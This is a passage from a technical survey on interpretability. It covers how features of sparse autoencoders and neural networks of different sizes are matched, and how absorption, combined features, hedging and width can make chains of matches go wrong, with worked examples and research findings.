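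Trained SAEs find the absorbed solution in toy data. Chanin and colleagues generated inputs from four concepts whose directions were at right angles and trained an SAE with four features. It recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. They then made the second concept occur only alongside the first, with the first present in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became the sum of both concepts' directions. By the formula above, this lowers average activity from 0.30 to 0.25.

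Absorption can also be partial. When the parent concept varied in strength, its feature still fired on inputs containing both parent and child, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it stopped firing once the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at 0.67 on inputs containing both. Absorption also occurred in an SAE with a fixed number of active features and no penalty on activity, presumably because leaving one feature inactive lets the SAE use another to reconstruct something else.

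### First-letter experiments and SAEBench

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used first letters, because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 prompts that ask for a word's first letter, trained a probe for each letter, and then applied a three-step test to each SAE:

1. Find the main features for the letter. A small classifier starts with the single best feature and adds another as long as each addition raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. A clean split, such as the one between "l" and "L", therefore counts as two main features and not as absorption.
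2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is silent.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer. The word counts as absorbed if the top contributor has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. All the SAEs tested showed some absorption, including the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and smaller sets trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Mean rates reached about 0.35. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, and there was no obvious pattern across layers.

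The absorbed letters varied widely from one SAE to another, so dictionaries with similar average absorption rates can have gaps in different letter features. The SAEs with the fewest active features tended to have letter features that were rarely wrong but missed many words, while those with the most had the opposite problem. Two SAEs that differ only in sparsity may therefore have features for the same concept that fire on different sets of inputs.

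The test misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed direction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, found both patterns by inspection and replaced the yes-or-no test with a fraction. For each word, let $M$ be the amount of the probe's direction that the main features contribute to the reconstruction, and $A$ the amount that other features contribute. If $M$ falls short of the amount in the model's own activation, the word's score is

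$$\frac{A}{A+M},$$

and otherwise it is 0. The SAE's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. If the main features supply three quarters of the letter direction and other features the rest, the score is 0.25. If the main features are silent, it is 1. The calculation doesn't require removing features from the model, so it works at every layer. The original test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2, by which point the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

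Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries are meant to keep broad features alongside narrow ones. It also got worse in Gemma Scope between 16,000 and one million features. They trained all their own SAEs on the same amount of data regardless of size, so undertraining of the larger ones might explain part of the trend. If the trend is real, broad features have more gaps in larger dictionaries, so composition is more likely to fail in chains between large dictionaries.

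### Are the rates an artefact of the thresholds?

Shi and colleagues object that the original rates depend on three thresholds set by hand and on the requirement that one feature dominate. They also note that no one has estimated how often the test falsely detects absorption, and that the test covers only spelling.

The SAEBench score mostly disables the hand-set cutoffs. Its minimum cosine with the probe is −1, its minimum share of the letter direction is 0, and any feature in the dictionary with a positive contribution can count as absorbing. Small contributions can then add up. Suppose the main features supply 90% of the letter direction and a hundred unrelated features supply 0.1% each. The word would score 0.1 although nothing had been absorbed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead requires, for what it calls full absorption,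 that the main features be nearly inactive and that the largest other contributor explain at least 40% of the letter direction. Absolute rates from the three versions aren't comparable.

The term "absorption" can also mislead because papers use it differently. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for something close to the reverse, where one shared parent direction replaces the features for its children. The paper distinguishes three meanings: the dictionary keeps only the parent, a child feature fails to fire on a particular input, or a feature fires on only some members of its concept. It places Chanin and colleagues' test under the third.

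Chanin and colleagues defend their thresholds by saying that each lies in the middle of a range that gives similar results: 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the next feature. The "short" example would pass anywhere in those ranges. They also tried a second way of scoring the model's answer, and the curve of absorption against sparsity had almost the same shape. They argue that the test probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores partial and shared cases.

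That is a good defence of the claim that absorption happens, which they designed the test to establish, but a weaker defence of any particular rate. The ranges come from looking at cases rather than from a published sensitivity analysis, and the rate is a lower bound only if false positives are rare. Better evidence for the trend with dictionary size is that it also appears in the SAEBench score, which uses very different cutoffs. However, both measures rely on first letters, and Chanin helped implement the SAEBench one.

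### Gaps in different places

A worked example shows how absorption can break a chain even when every dictionary has the right broad feature. Suppose a concept covers 100 equally common words. In dictionary A, the parent feature fires on all 100. In dictionary B, features for individual words have absorbed 20 of them, and in dictionary C they have absorbed a different 20. Define the overlap of two features as the number of words on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. Then

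$$\text{A–B} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8,\qquad \text{A–C} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8,\qquad \text{B–C} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.6.$$

With a threshold of 0.7, A matches B and C, but B doesn't match C. A chain from B through A to C therefore pairs B with C, although direct matching doesn't. This is arguably the better result, because all three features stand for the same concept. A chain from A through B to C stops at B and misses the direct match between A and C.

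B and C can fail to match even if some of their missing words are the same. If each loses 20 words independently at random, they share about 64 words out of 96, an overlap of 0.67, which is still too low. To reach 0.7, at least 6 of the 20 missing words must be the same. Real SAEs trained on the same text may well meet this condition, since common words are more likely to get their own features in both. The published breakdown is by letter rather than by word, so it doesn't show whether they do.

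The measured absorption rates don't convert directly into overlaps, because they count each word in the vocabulary once. In running text, losing one very common word such as "she" could reduce the overlap more than losing twenty rare ones.

Whether B and C match also depends on the activation measure. Suvorikova and colleagues use the average product of two features' activations, scaled so that identical patterns score 1. If B and C are simply on or off, they score $60/\sqrt{80 \times 80} = 0.75$ and pass the same cutoff of 0.7. Ordinary correlation gives nearly the same score when the concept is rare. At the correlation cutoff of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues used, B and C would stop matching only if each lost more than a third of the words, with no lost words in common.

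Decoder cosine can miss the problem entirely. In the proof above, the parent's decoder direction stays at $p$ however much the child absorbs, so the parents in A, B and C all have a cosine of 1 with each other. Matching by direction is then transitive, and a label such as "starts with S" can safely be passed from A to B to C. But using C's feature as a detector in place of B's would change the answer on 40 of the 100 words.

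Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal in which 2 of the 22 features that matched a known concept with a cosine above 0.90 never fired when that concept was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, up to 17 never fired. The experiment doesn't measure absorption, because these features missed every case of their concept rather than only some, but it does show that a very high cosine doesn't guarantee that a feature fires.

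### A feature that points both ways

The absorbing feature causes a different error, because its direction contains both concepts. Suppose dictionary A has a "starts with S" feature with direction $p$, and dictionary C has a separate "short" feature with direction $s$, at right angles to $p$. Between them is dictionary B, where the "short" feature has absorbed the S direction. If the two parts are equally strong, its direction is $(p+s)/\sqrt{2}$, and

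$$\cos\!\left(p, \tfrac{p+s}{\sqrt2}\right) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{p+s}{\sqrt2}, s\right) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.707,\qquad \cos(p,s) = 0.$$

Both links pass a cutoff of 0.7, so the chain matches "starts with S" to "short". The angles are the same as in the earlier example (0, 45 and 90 degrees), but here absorption explains why the middle feature lies between the other two.

The example only just works at a cutoff of 0.7. If the parent part is $c$ times as strong as the specific part, the two cosines are $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ and $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. Their squares add to 1, so both can exceed 0.7 only when $c$ is between about 0.98 and 1.02. At the cutoff of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma Scope, $c$ can be between about 0.44 and 2.29.

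Measured cases mostly fall outside even that range. The absorbing features that Chanin and colleagues detected typically had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Their cosine with the parent feature could be somewhat higher, since the parent's own cosine with the probe was only about 0.6 in the "short" example, but it would have to be several times higher to reach 0.7. The "ab" feature that Peng and colleagues found in their 2,048-feature dictionary comes closer, with a cosine of about 0.4 to the direction for initial "a". False links of this kind are therefore probably uncommon under a strict cutoff. The best-partner rule with no cutoff is riskier because it forces a match, and an absorbing feature is a likely one when the middle dictionary has no parent feature left.

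Activation overlap fails in the opposite way. The absorbing feature and the separate "short" feature fire on exactly the same word, so their activations look identical even though the absorbing feature also carries the S direction. Removing the absorbing feature takes away both concepts, while removing the "short" feature takes away only one. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the parent and specific concepts push the model's output in opposite directions and the parent's effect is twice as strong. The two features still have an activation similarity of 1, but their removals change the output in opposite directions.

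The following values are calculated from the two worked examples, assuming that "short" is one of the parent's 100 equally common words.

| Pair of features | Decoder cosine | Activation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete parent and parent with 20 words missing | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two parents with different sets of 20 words missing | 1 | 0.6 |
| Complete parent and absorbing "short" feature | 0.707 | 0.01 |
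| Absorbing "short" feature and separate "short" feature | 0.707 | 1 |
| Complete parent and separate "short" feature | 0 | 0.01 |

Requiring a match to pass both measures at 0.7 would remove the false link, because the complete parent and the absorbing feature fire together on only one word in a hundred. It would not repair the chain in the first example, since the two incomplete parents would still fail the overlap measure. The two "short" features would also still match, even though only one of them carries the letter S.

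## How combined and merged features link unrelated concepts

An absorbing feature represents two concepts, one of which is a special case of the other ("short" is a word that starts with S), so a chain that goes wrong at that feature still stays on one topic. Other features join concepts with no such connection, like a colour and a shape. Large dictionaries tend to learn combined features, which represent two or more independent concepts occurring together. Small dictionaries have too few features to give each concept its own, so they tend to learn merged features, which mix correlated concepts.

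### Why training produces combined features

Leask and colleagues illustrate combined features with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have one feature per colour and one per shape, six in all, with two active for every coloured shape. It can also have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The second version lowers total activity, as absorption does, but needs three more features, which a large dictionary has room for. With two colours and two shapes, both versions need four features.

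*Sparse autoencoders find composed features* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested the two-by-two case with a toy network trained on inputs that always contained one concept from each of two pairs. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned combined features, and penalising similar decoder directions didn't help. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one concept, the SAEs found the separate concepts more often, but not reliably. A reader objected, and Anders agreed, that in one version of the experiment the activations lay entirely along the diagonals between the concepts, so the combined directions were the natural ones for that data. Concepts in real text seldom come in such strict pairs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how common combined features are in language models.

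Combined features also stop being sparser when several concepts of each kind occur at once. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the two-by-two grid as its example, and one of its writers gives a counterexample in a reply. The counterexample has two sets of nine concepts, with three from each set present on average. Separate features need a dictionary of 18 with 6 active, while combined features need 81 with 9 active. In general, when $a$ concepts are present from one set and $b$ from the other, $a+b$ separate features or $ab$ combined features are active. Combined features are therefore sparser only if one of the sets contributes a single concept at a time.

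The post mainly argues that one layer's activations can't show whether later layers read colour and shape separately or use the combinations. One commenter replied that this hardly matters for a human reader, since "red square" and "red circle" together contain all the information about red. The difference matters more for matching, because the usual rules compare features one at a time.

### Following links through the grid

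The figures for the grid are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the six concept directions are at right angles and that each combined feature points halfway between its colour and its shape. Its cosine with each is about 0.707, as for the absorbing "short" feature, so it matches both at a cutoff of 0.7. A chain can run from a six-feature dictionary through the nine-feature one to another six-feature dictionary. "Blue" in the first dictionary matches blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, and each of these matches both "blue" and its own shape in the last. The chain therefore links "blue" to "blue", "circle", "square" and "triangle", and only the first of these is correct. Across all six starting features, the chain produces 24 pairs, of which 18 are wrong. Comparing the two six-feature dictionaries directly finds exactly the six correct pairs.

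The other matching rules return fewer pairs, but tiny differences decide which ones, because each combined feature is equally close to its colour and its shape. If ties break at random, the best-partner rule takes "blue" back to "blue" half the time and to a shape the other half. One-to-one assignment can use only six of the nine combined features. By symmetry, it pairs each combined feature with its colour a third of the time, with its shape a third of the time, and with nothing otherwise, so the chain from "blue" is equally likely to return to "blue", end at a shape or break.

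Errors also occur on the opposite route, from a nine-feature dictionary through a six-feature one to another nine-feature one. "Blue square" matches "blue" and "square", which in turn match the five combined features that are blue or square. Two combined features that share only a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, so direct comparison at a threshold of 0.7 does not match them. At a threshold of 0.4, direct comparison also matches "blue square" to all five. Composed and direct matches then agree, so the matching is transitive on this route, but four in five matches are wrong.

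A clean split, such as the base64 example in which one parent has three children, behaves differently from the grid. The table compares the two when the chain follows every link. In each case, exactly one of the features reached is correct.

| Dictionaries in the chain | Reached from a base64 feature | Reached from a grid feature |
|---|---|---|
| Small, large, small | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Large, small, large | 3 | 5 of 9 |
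| Small, large, small, large, small | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Large, small, large, small, large | 3 | 9 of 9 |

In a clean split, every child has one parent, so the features form a tree. A chain of matches can wrongly link the children of one parent to each other, but it can't reach another parent. Zhang and colleagues define hierarchy as inclusion between the sets of inputs on which concepts occur, which allows a concept to have several parents. Inputs with blue squares, for example, belong to both the blue inputs and the square inputs, so a chain can cross from one parent to the other. It can go from "blue" to "blue square", then to "square", "red square" and finally "red", which never occurs together with blue. The 18 links between the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries join all fifteen features into one group, so treating everything reachable as a match (the transitive closure) would erase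 every distinction in the grid.

How easily a combined feature links unrelated concepts depends on the cosine cutoff for a match. For a feature to have a cosine of at least 0.7 with each of two concepts at right angles, those two must account for at least 98% of its squared length, since $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.98$. A feature that combines three such concepts equally has a cosine of only 0.577 with each, so it matches none of them. At a cutoff of 0.4, a feature could match as many as six such concepts. If two concepts have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, an equal combination has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each, or 0.81 at $\rho = 0.3$. Under a strict cutoff, combined features are therefore more likely to link somewhat similar concepts than unrelated ones.

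Activation correlation doesn't remove the problem. If coloured shapes are rare and all nine combinations are equally common, "blue square" has a correlation of about 0.58 with both "blue" and "square", which correlate with each other at only about 0.33. At the cutoff of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues used for their lineages, the chain still links "blue" to "square" through "blue square", although their direct correlation is too low to count as a match.

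### What meta-SAEs found

Leask and colleagues used their meta-SAEs to test whether real SAE features are combinations. A meta-SAE approximates each decoder direction as a sum of a few shared directions. They trained one with 2,304 meta-features on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-features per decoder direction and explained 55.47% of the variance.

Their best-known example is a feature for Albert Einstein. Its meta-features stand for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

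To test whether such breakdowns make sense beyond a few good examples, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the features and meta-features. They showed it the descriptions of one feature's active meta-features and asked which of five feature descriptions fitted best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options came from random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

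Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights, and that the study did not test activations or the effects of interventions. So the study doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" out of "scientist" and "German". Levinson (2026) goes further in *MetaSAEs*, allowing that "Einstein" may be a perfectly good use of a dictionary entry. "Einstein" also differs from "blue square", because being a scientist and being German are fixed facts about one person. The feature is therefore better described as a narrow concept with several parents than as a chance combination of independent concepts. The two kinds of feature are equally troublesome for a chain of matches, because each has more than one parent that the chain could lead to.

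We can use the 55% figure to estimate how often these features would mislead a chain. If we treat variance explained as a share of squared length, an average feature falls far short of the 98% that two links at 0.7 require. Four equal meta-features at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of about 0.37 with the feature, too low even for a cutoff of 0.4. Under a strict cutoff, combined features therefore probably end more chains than they misdirect. There are exceptions, since SAE stitching did find large-dictionary features that were close to several small-dictionary ones. Without a cutoff, the best-partner rule would still match "Einstein" to whichever of its parts was strongest.

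### Merged features in small dictionaries

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs that have fewer features than the data has concepts. They found that a feature mixes in part of any correlated concept that has no feature of its own, and called this hedging. Ideally, each feature would represent only one concept.

Their simplest model has two concepts at right angles and an SAE with a single feature. One concept is present in 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how the other depends on it:

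| How often the other concept occurs with the main one, and without it | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|
| 20% and 20% (independent) | The main concept alone |
| 20% and 0% (parent and child) | The parent plus some of the child |
| 20% and 10% (positively correlated) | A mixture under a weak sparsity penalty, the main concept alone under a strong one |
| 10% and 20% (negatively correlated) | The main concept minus some of the other |

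With two features, the SAE recovered both concepts in the correlated cases, so the shortage of features was to blame. (A parent and child would be absorbed instead.)

The cause is the reconstruction error, as a short calculation for the parent and child shows. Let $p$ and $s$ be their directions, and let the feature's direction be $\cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,s$. The feature can reconstruct only the part of an input that lies along this direction. If the parent occurs alone with probability $P_p$ and with the child with probability $P_{ps}$, the best angle is the one that maximises

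$$P_p\cos^2\theta + P_{ps}(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2P_{ps}}{P_p}.$$

The angle is zero only if the child never occurs. In the toy model, $P_p = 0.20$ and $P_{ps} = 0.05$, so the child's share of the direction should be 0.24 times the parent's. Chanin and colleagues measured about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help because the child never occurs without the parent, so a feature that tilts towards the child doesn't fire on any more inputs.

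The formula also shows when a merged feature would match both concepts. The child must be present in at least 96% of the parent's cases at a cutoff of 0.7, and in at least 35% at a cutoff of 0.4. If a large dictionary has separate features for the parent and child, matches through the merged feature could then link them in either direction. Negative correlation can't create such a link because it turns the feature away from the other concept, but it can weaken a correct match.

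Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so hedging there has to be measured indirectly. Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training an unextended copy on the same text. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that now had its own feature, its decoder direction should shift away from that concept. They measured how much of the difference between the old features' decoder directions in the two SAEs lay in the space spanned by the new features, then subtracted the amount that lay in the space spanned by 64 random directions. They used decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

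On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 features, this "hedging degree" was by far the highest at 4,096 features and below. It fell as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. In one case, the new feature responded to links to CSS files, which set the styling of a web page. The old feature that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

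The trend with size is convincing, but the claim that even the largest SAEs hedge is less secure. Trained features tend to lie in the directions where activations vary most, and ordinary training noise may too, so random directions could be too easy a baseline. The score is also an average shift that depends on how many features are added, so it can't be converted into the share of features that would pass a matching cutoff with two concepts.

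Besides dictionary size, the number of active features allowed per input matters. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that allowing too few mixes correlated concepts, and that many common SAEs allow too few. Levinson measured correlations between the features of two SAEs trained on GPT-2 Large, each with 20,480 features. One was an ordinary SAE, and the other had a penalty for any decoder direction that a meta-SAE could easily rebuild from shared parts, which lowered the average correlation between features by 7.5%. The ordinary SAE had a single feature for the word "too", while the penalised one had separate features for "excessively" and "also". The single feature's correlations with these were 0.71 and 0.80, so at a cutoff of 0.5 or even 0.7, a chain through the ordinary SAE would link "excessively" to "also". Their direct correlation isn't reported, but the two figures imply that it is at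 least 0.14.

A language model scored the description of the single "too" feature at 0.73, higher than those of its two replacements (0.68 and 0.17). A high description score therefore doesn't show that a chain of matches can safely pass through a feature.

No dictionary size avoids all these problems, because merging gets worse in small dictionaries while absorption and combination get worse in large ones. Nested Matryoshka SAEs help with the large-dictionary problems. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured an absorption rate of 0.05 with 40 active features per token, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. Features were also less similar to their nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which they take as a sign of less combination, though less splitting would have the same effect. But the inner levels are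 themselves small dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues show that they hedge more. Giving those levels less weight in training can make hedging and absorption cancel out. In a toy model, this worked almost perfectly when all the child features were equally common, but no single weight could balance child features of very different frequencies.

### Is the largest dictionary a common refinement?

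If features split cleanly, matching them through the largest dictionary could avoid chains between small dictionaries. Every feature of the largest dictionary would belong to exactly one feature in each smaller dictionary, making the largest a common refinement of the others. Two small-dictionary features would then match when they had the same set of children in the largest.

Combined features don't by themselves prevent us from telling concepts apart by comparing their full sets of child features. Each of the nine features in the grid covers the inputs with one combination of colour and shape, so "blue" has three child features and "square" has three. The two sets share only the "blue square" feature, so comparing the full sets still distinguishes "blue" from "square", although following the shared feature alone does not.

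The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Ten independent properties with three values each need 30 separate features but 59,049 combined ones, more than half the size of the largest GPT-2 dictionary in the study by Leask and colleagues. A real dictionary has to omit most combinations, and another dictionary may keep different ones. Einstein gets a feature, presumably because the name is common, but most pairings of a profession and a nationality won't. Merged features are also difficult because their directions depend on how often the concepts occur together. A list of children can't show that "rel" also points partly towards CSS.

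The order even seems partly reversed, with large-dictionary features being sums of small-dictionary ones. Leask and colleagues found that their 2,304 meta-features closely resembled the 3,072 features of an ordinary SAE. When they replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible features, and advise choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but the pressure towards combined features gives no reason to expect that further growth alone would make the largest dictionary a common refinement.

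## Matches between networks of different widths

Many-to-one matches also arise between networks of different widths, where width is the number of neurons in a layer. These networks don't share an activation space, so researchers usually match their features by activation correlation rather than decoder cosine.

### Neurons in networks of equal width

Even networks of equal width don't match neuron for neuron. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers based on the design of AlexNet, a network from 2012, varying only the random starting weights. They then correlated the units of two networks, layer by layer, over the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

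| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues matched units both by best partner and by one-to-one assignment. Both methods gave the same partner for most units, especially the well-matched ones, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same group of concepts. For example, if one network had six units for faces and the other had five, one-to-one assignment would give five of the six a sensible partner and match the sixth to an almost unrelated unit.

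If so, several units together might stand in for a missing partner. To test this, they trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units to predict each target unit, and the penalty raised the error from 0.170 to 0.235. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5. These numbers aren't counts of the pieces of a split unit, because the map can also use units that merely correlate with the target. In layers 3 to 5, where most of the unmatched units are, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether those units have a counterpart spread over several others or no counterpart at all.

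When they clustered the first-layer units by these weights, they found small groups that corresponded across networks. For example, four units in each network covered the same four-dimensional space. They concluded that networks share such spaces but not the particular units that span them. They left networks with different layer sizes to future work.

### Exact copies in wider networks

Copying neurons is the simplest way for extra width to produce many-to-one matches. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this for networks with one hidden layer, replacing a "parent neuron" with several "daughter neurons" that keep the parent's input weights and divide its output weight among them. The daughters all compute the same activation, so the wider network has the same output as the narrow one. If the training gradient is zero for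 the narrow network, it is also zero for the wider one. But the wider network may be at a saddle, which training can leave, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training of wide networks ends with copies.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the exact condition for networks with several layers. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the narrow network. In the wide network, let $W_{(i,a),(j,b)}$ be the weight from copy $b$ of neuron $j$ to copy $a$ of neuron $i$. Every copy of $i$ must receive the original total:

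$$\sum_b W_{(i,a),(j,b)} = W_{ij} \quad \text{for every copy } a.$$

The copies of $i$ may divide this total differently. If $W_{ij} = 6$ and neuron $j$ has two copies, one copy of $i$ could have weights of 3 and 3 and another could have 5 and 1.

Copies harm a chain less than split concepts do. Suppose two wide networks each have three copies of a neuron that a narrow network has once. A chain from one wide network to the other through the narrow one links every copy to every copy, making nine pairs. All nine are correct as far as activations go, because every copy fires identically, whereas six of the nine links in the base64 example were errors. The matched neurons may still differ in their effects. Removing a copy that carries a tenth of the output weight changes the output much less than removing the parent neuron in the narrow network does.

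### Why a wide network seems to match everything

Extra neurons may also respond to extra concepts. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate the consequences with three small networks. X and Y have three features each and nothing in common. Z has six, three identical to those of X and three identical to those of Y. A common way to score two networks is to average the similarity between each feature and its best partner:

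$$s(X,Z) = \frac{1}{n_X}\sum_{i} \max_j \, \text{sim}(x_i, z_j),$$

where $n_X$ is the number of features in X. This gives 1 for X with Z, 1 for Y with Z and 0 for X with Y. Someone who sees only the first two scores could easily conclude that X and Y match each other. A one-to-one assignment that uses every feature of the narrower network gives the same three scores.

A wide network gets high scores under both rules because its unmatched features don't lower the score. The score measures only whether Z has something similar to each feature of X, which becomes more likely as Z gets more features. In the other direction, from Z to X, the score is 0.5, because three of Z's six features have a perfect partner in X and three have none. A study that matches only from the narrow network to the wide one doesn't compute this second score.

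Khosla and Williams propose a score that has to use all of both networks. Each of the three features in X has a weight of 1/3 to distribute, and each of the six in Z must receive 1/6. The best that a feature in X can do is send 1/6 to its twin and the other 1/6 to features from the Y half, where the similarity is 0. The total is

$$3 \times \tfrac16 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac16 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

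This score is the same in both directions, and the distance built from the same weights obeys the triangle inequality.

The worked cases below show how the scores change with different uses of extra width. In each case, Z has twice as many features as X.

| What the wide network Z contains | Best partner, X to Z | Best partner, Z to X | Score that uses all of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature of X, plus as many unrelated ones | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
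| Two exact copies of every feature of X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two children for every feature of X, each with a similarity of 0.7 to it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The symmetric score therefore penalises features that have no counterpart, not width itself. This penalty can also be misleading, because if Z had ten times as many features as X, including a perfect match for every feature in X, the score would be only 0.1.

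The false conclusion about X and Y comes from chaining scores, not matches. With a cutoff, a feature in X matches its twin in Z, but the twin has no match in Y, so the chain ends. X and Y then have no composed or direct matches, and the matching is transitive. The chain goes wrong only without a cutoff, because each twin must then be matched to some feature in Y.

A wider network also offers more candidates for each match, which raises the highest correlation expected by chance. For ordinary features this effect is small. If correlations between unrelated features follow a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. With 10,000 independent inputs, one standard deviation is 0.01, so going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the best chance correlation only from about 0.03 to 0.05. Chance matches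 are a bigger concern for rare features, because two features that each fire only once in the sample have a correlation of 1 if they happen to fire on the same token.

Width also inflates many scores that compare two whole layers without matching features. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated what happens when two sets of activations are independent. Suppose their widths are $d_X$ and $d_Y$, there are $n$ inputs, and every activation has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The squared covariances between the two layers then add up, on average, to

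$$\frac{d_X\, d_Y}{n-1},$$

which is not zero. After the usual scaling, the score for unrelated layers grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. Doubling both widths therefore roughly doubles it. Searching over all pairs of layers and reporting the highest score adds a further bias, which is larger for deeper models.

Their correction is to shuffle which inputs correspond, recompute the score many times, and count only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. When they applied it to the claim that networks converge on a common representation as they grow, most of the convergence in whole-layer scores disappeared, but the overlap between networks in each input's nearest neighbours remained. With $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours per input, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width. A chain of uncorrected whole-layer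 scores through a very wide model could therefore look strong even if the models at its ends had little in common.

### How single neurons change as models grow

Requiring matches to be mutual rules out many-to-one matches. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match by activation correlation, and called the neurons in these pairs Rosetta Neurons. They compared language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens of text per comparison. They also compared vision models with up to 5 billion parameters.

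The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. By this rule, the number of matched neurons would rise 7-fold to 15-fold over that range, while their share of all neurons would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks produced few matches and showed no trend with size. The trend also disappeared when the researchers scrambled which inputs corresponded, so having more candidates doesn't by itself explain the growth.

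Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition among concepts for neurons. In their mathematical model, the importance of the $r$-th most important concept falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. In a network with $N$ neurons, the number of top concepts that get clean neurons is proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$, and the rest are mixed in ways that differ from network to network. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Peng and colleagues give a similar account of SAEs, in which larger dictionaries recover more of the features, starting with the most common.

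Splitting or copying could also lower the matched share. If a wide network had several copies of a neuron, the two-way rule would leave most of them unmatched. But copies should be as selective as the neurons they duplicate. The researchers measured selectivity by checking whether a neuron's output direction favoured a small set of tokens. In the Pythia models, matched neurons became more selective with scale, while the average selectivity of unmatched neurons stayed near zero. Most unmatched neurons are therefore probably mixtures, not spare copies, although a minority could be split neurons without raising the average much.

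The matched neurons also became more specialised in larger models, firing more on code and mathematics. One matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia responds to JavaScript. When the researchers used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, it scored an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also fires on JavaScript. Such a neuron might replace a broader "code" neuron in smaller models, which would be splitting across models, but the study can't show this because it paired models of similar size.

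The researchers chained matches to find neurons shared by three model families, taking the OPT neurons that had matches in both Pythia and Qwen2.5. The corresponding Pythia and Qwen2.5 neurons form a composed match, and the definition doesn't require them to match each other directly. The two-way rule also sets no minimum correlation, so either link may be weak. The three-family counts followed the same kind of power law as the two-family counts, but that doesn't test transitivity.

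### One-to-one and many-to-one matching across language models

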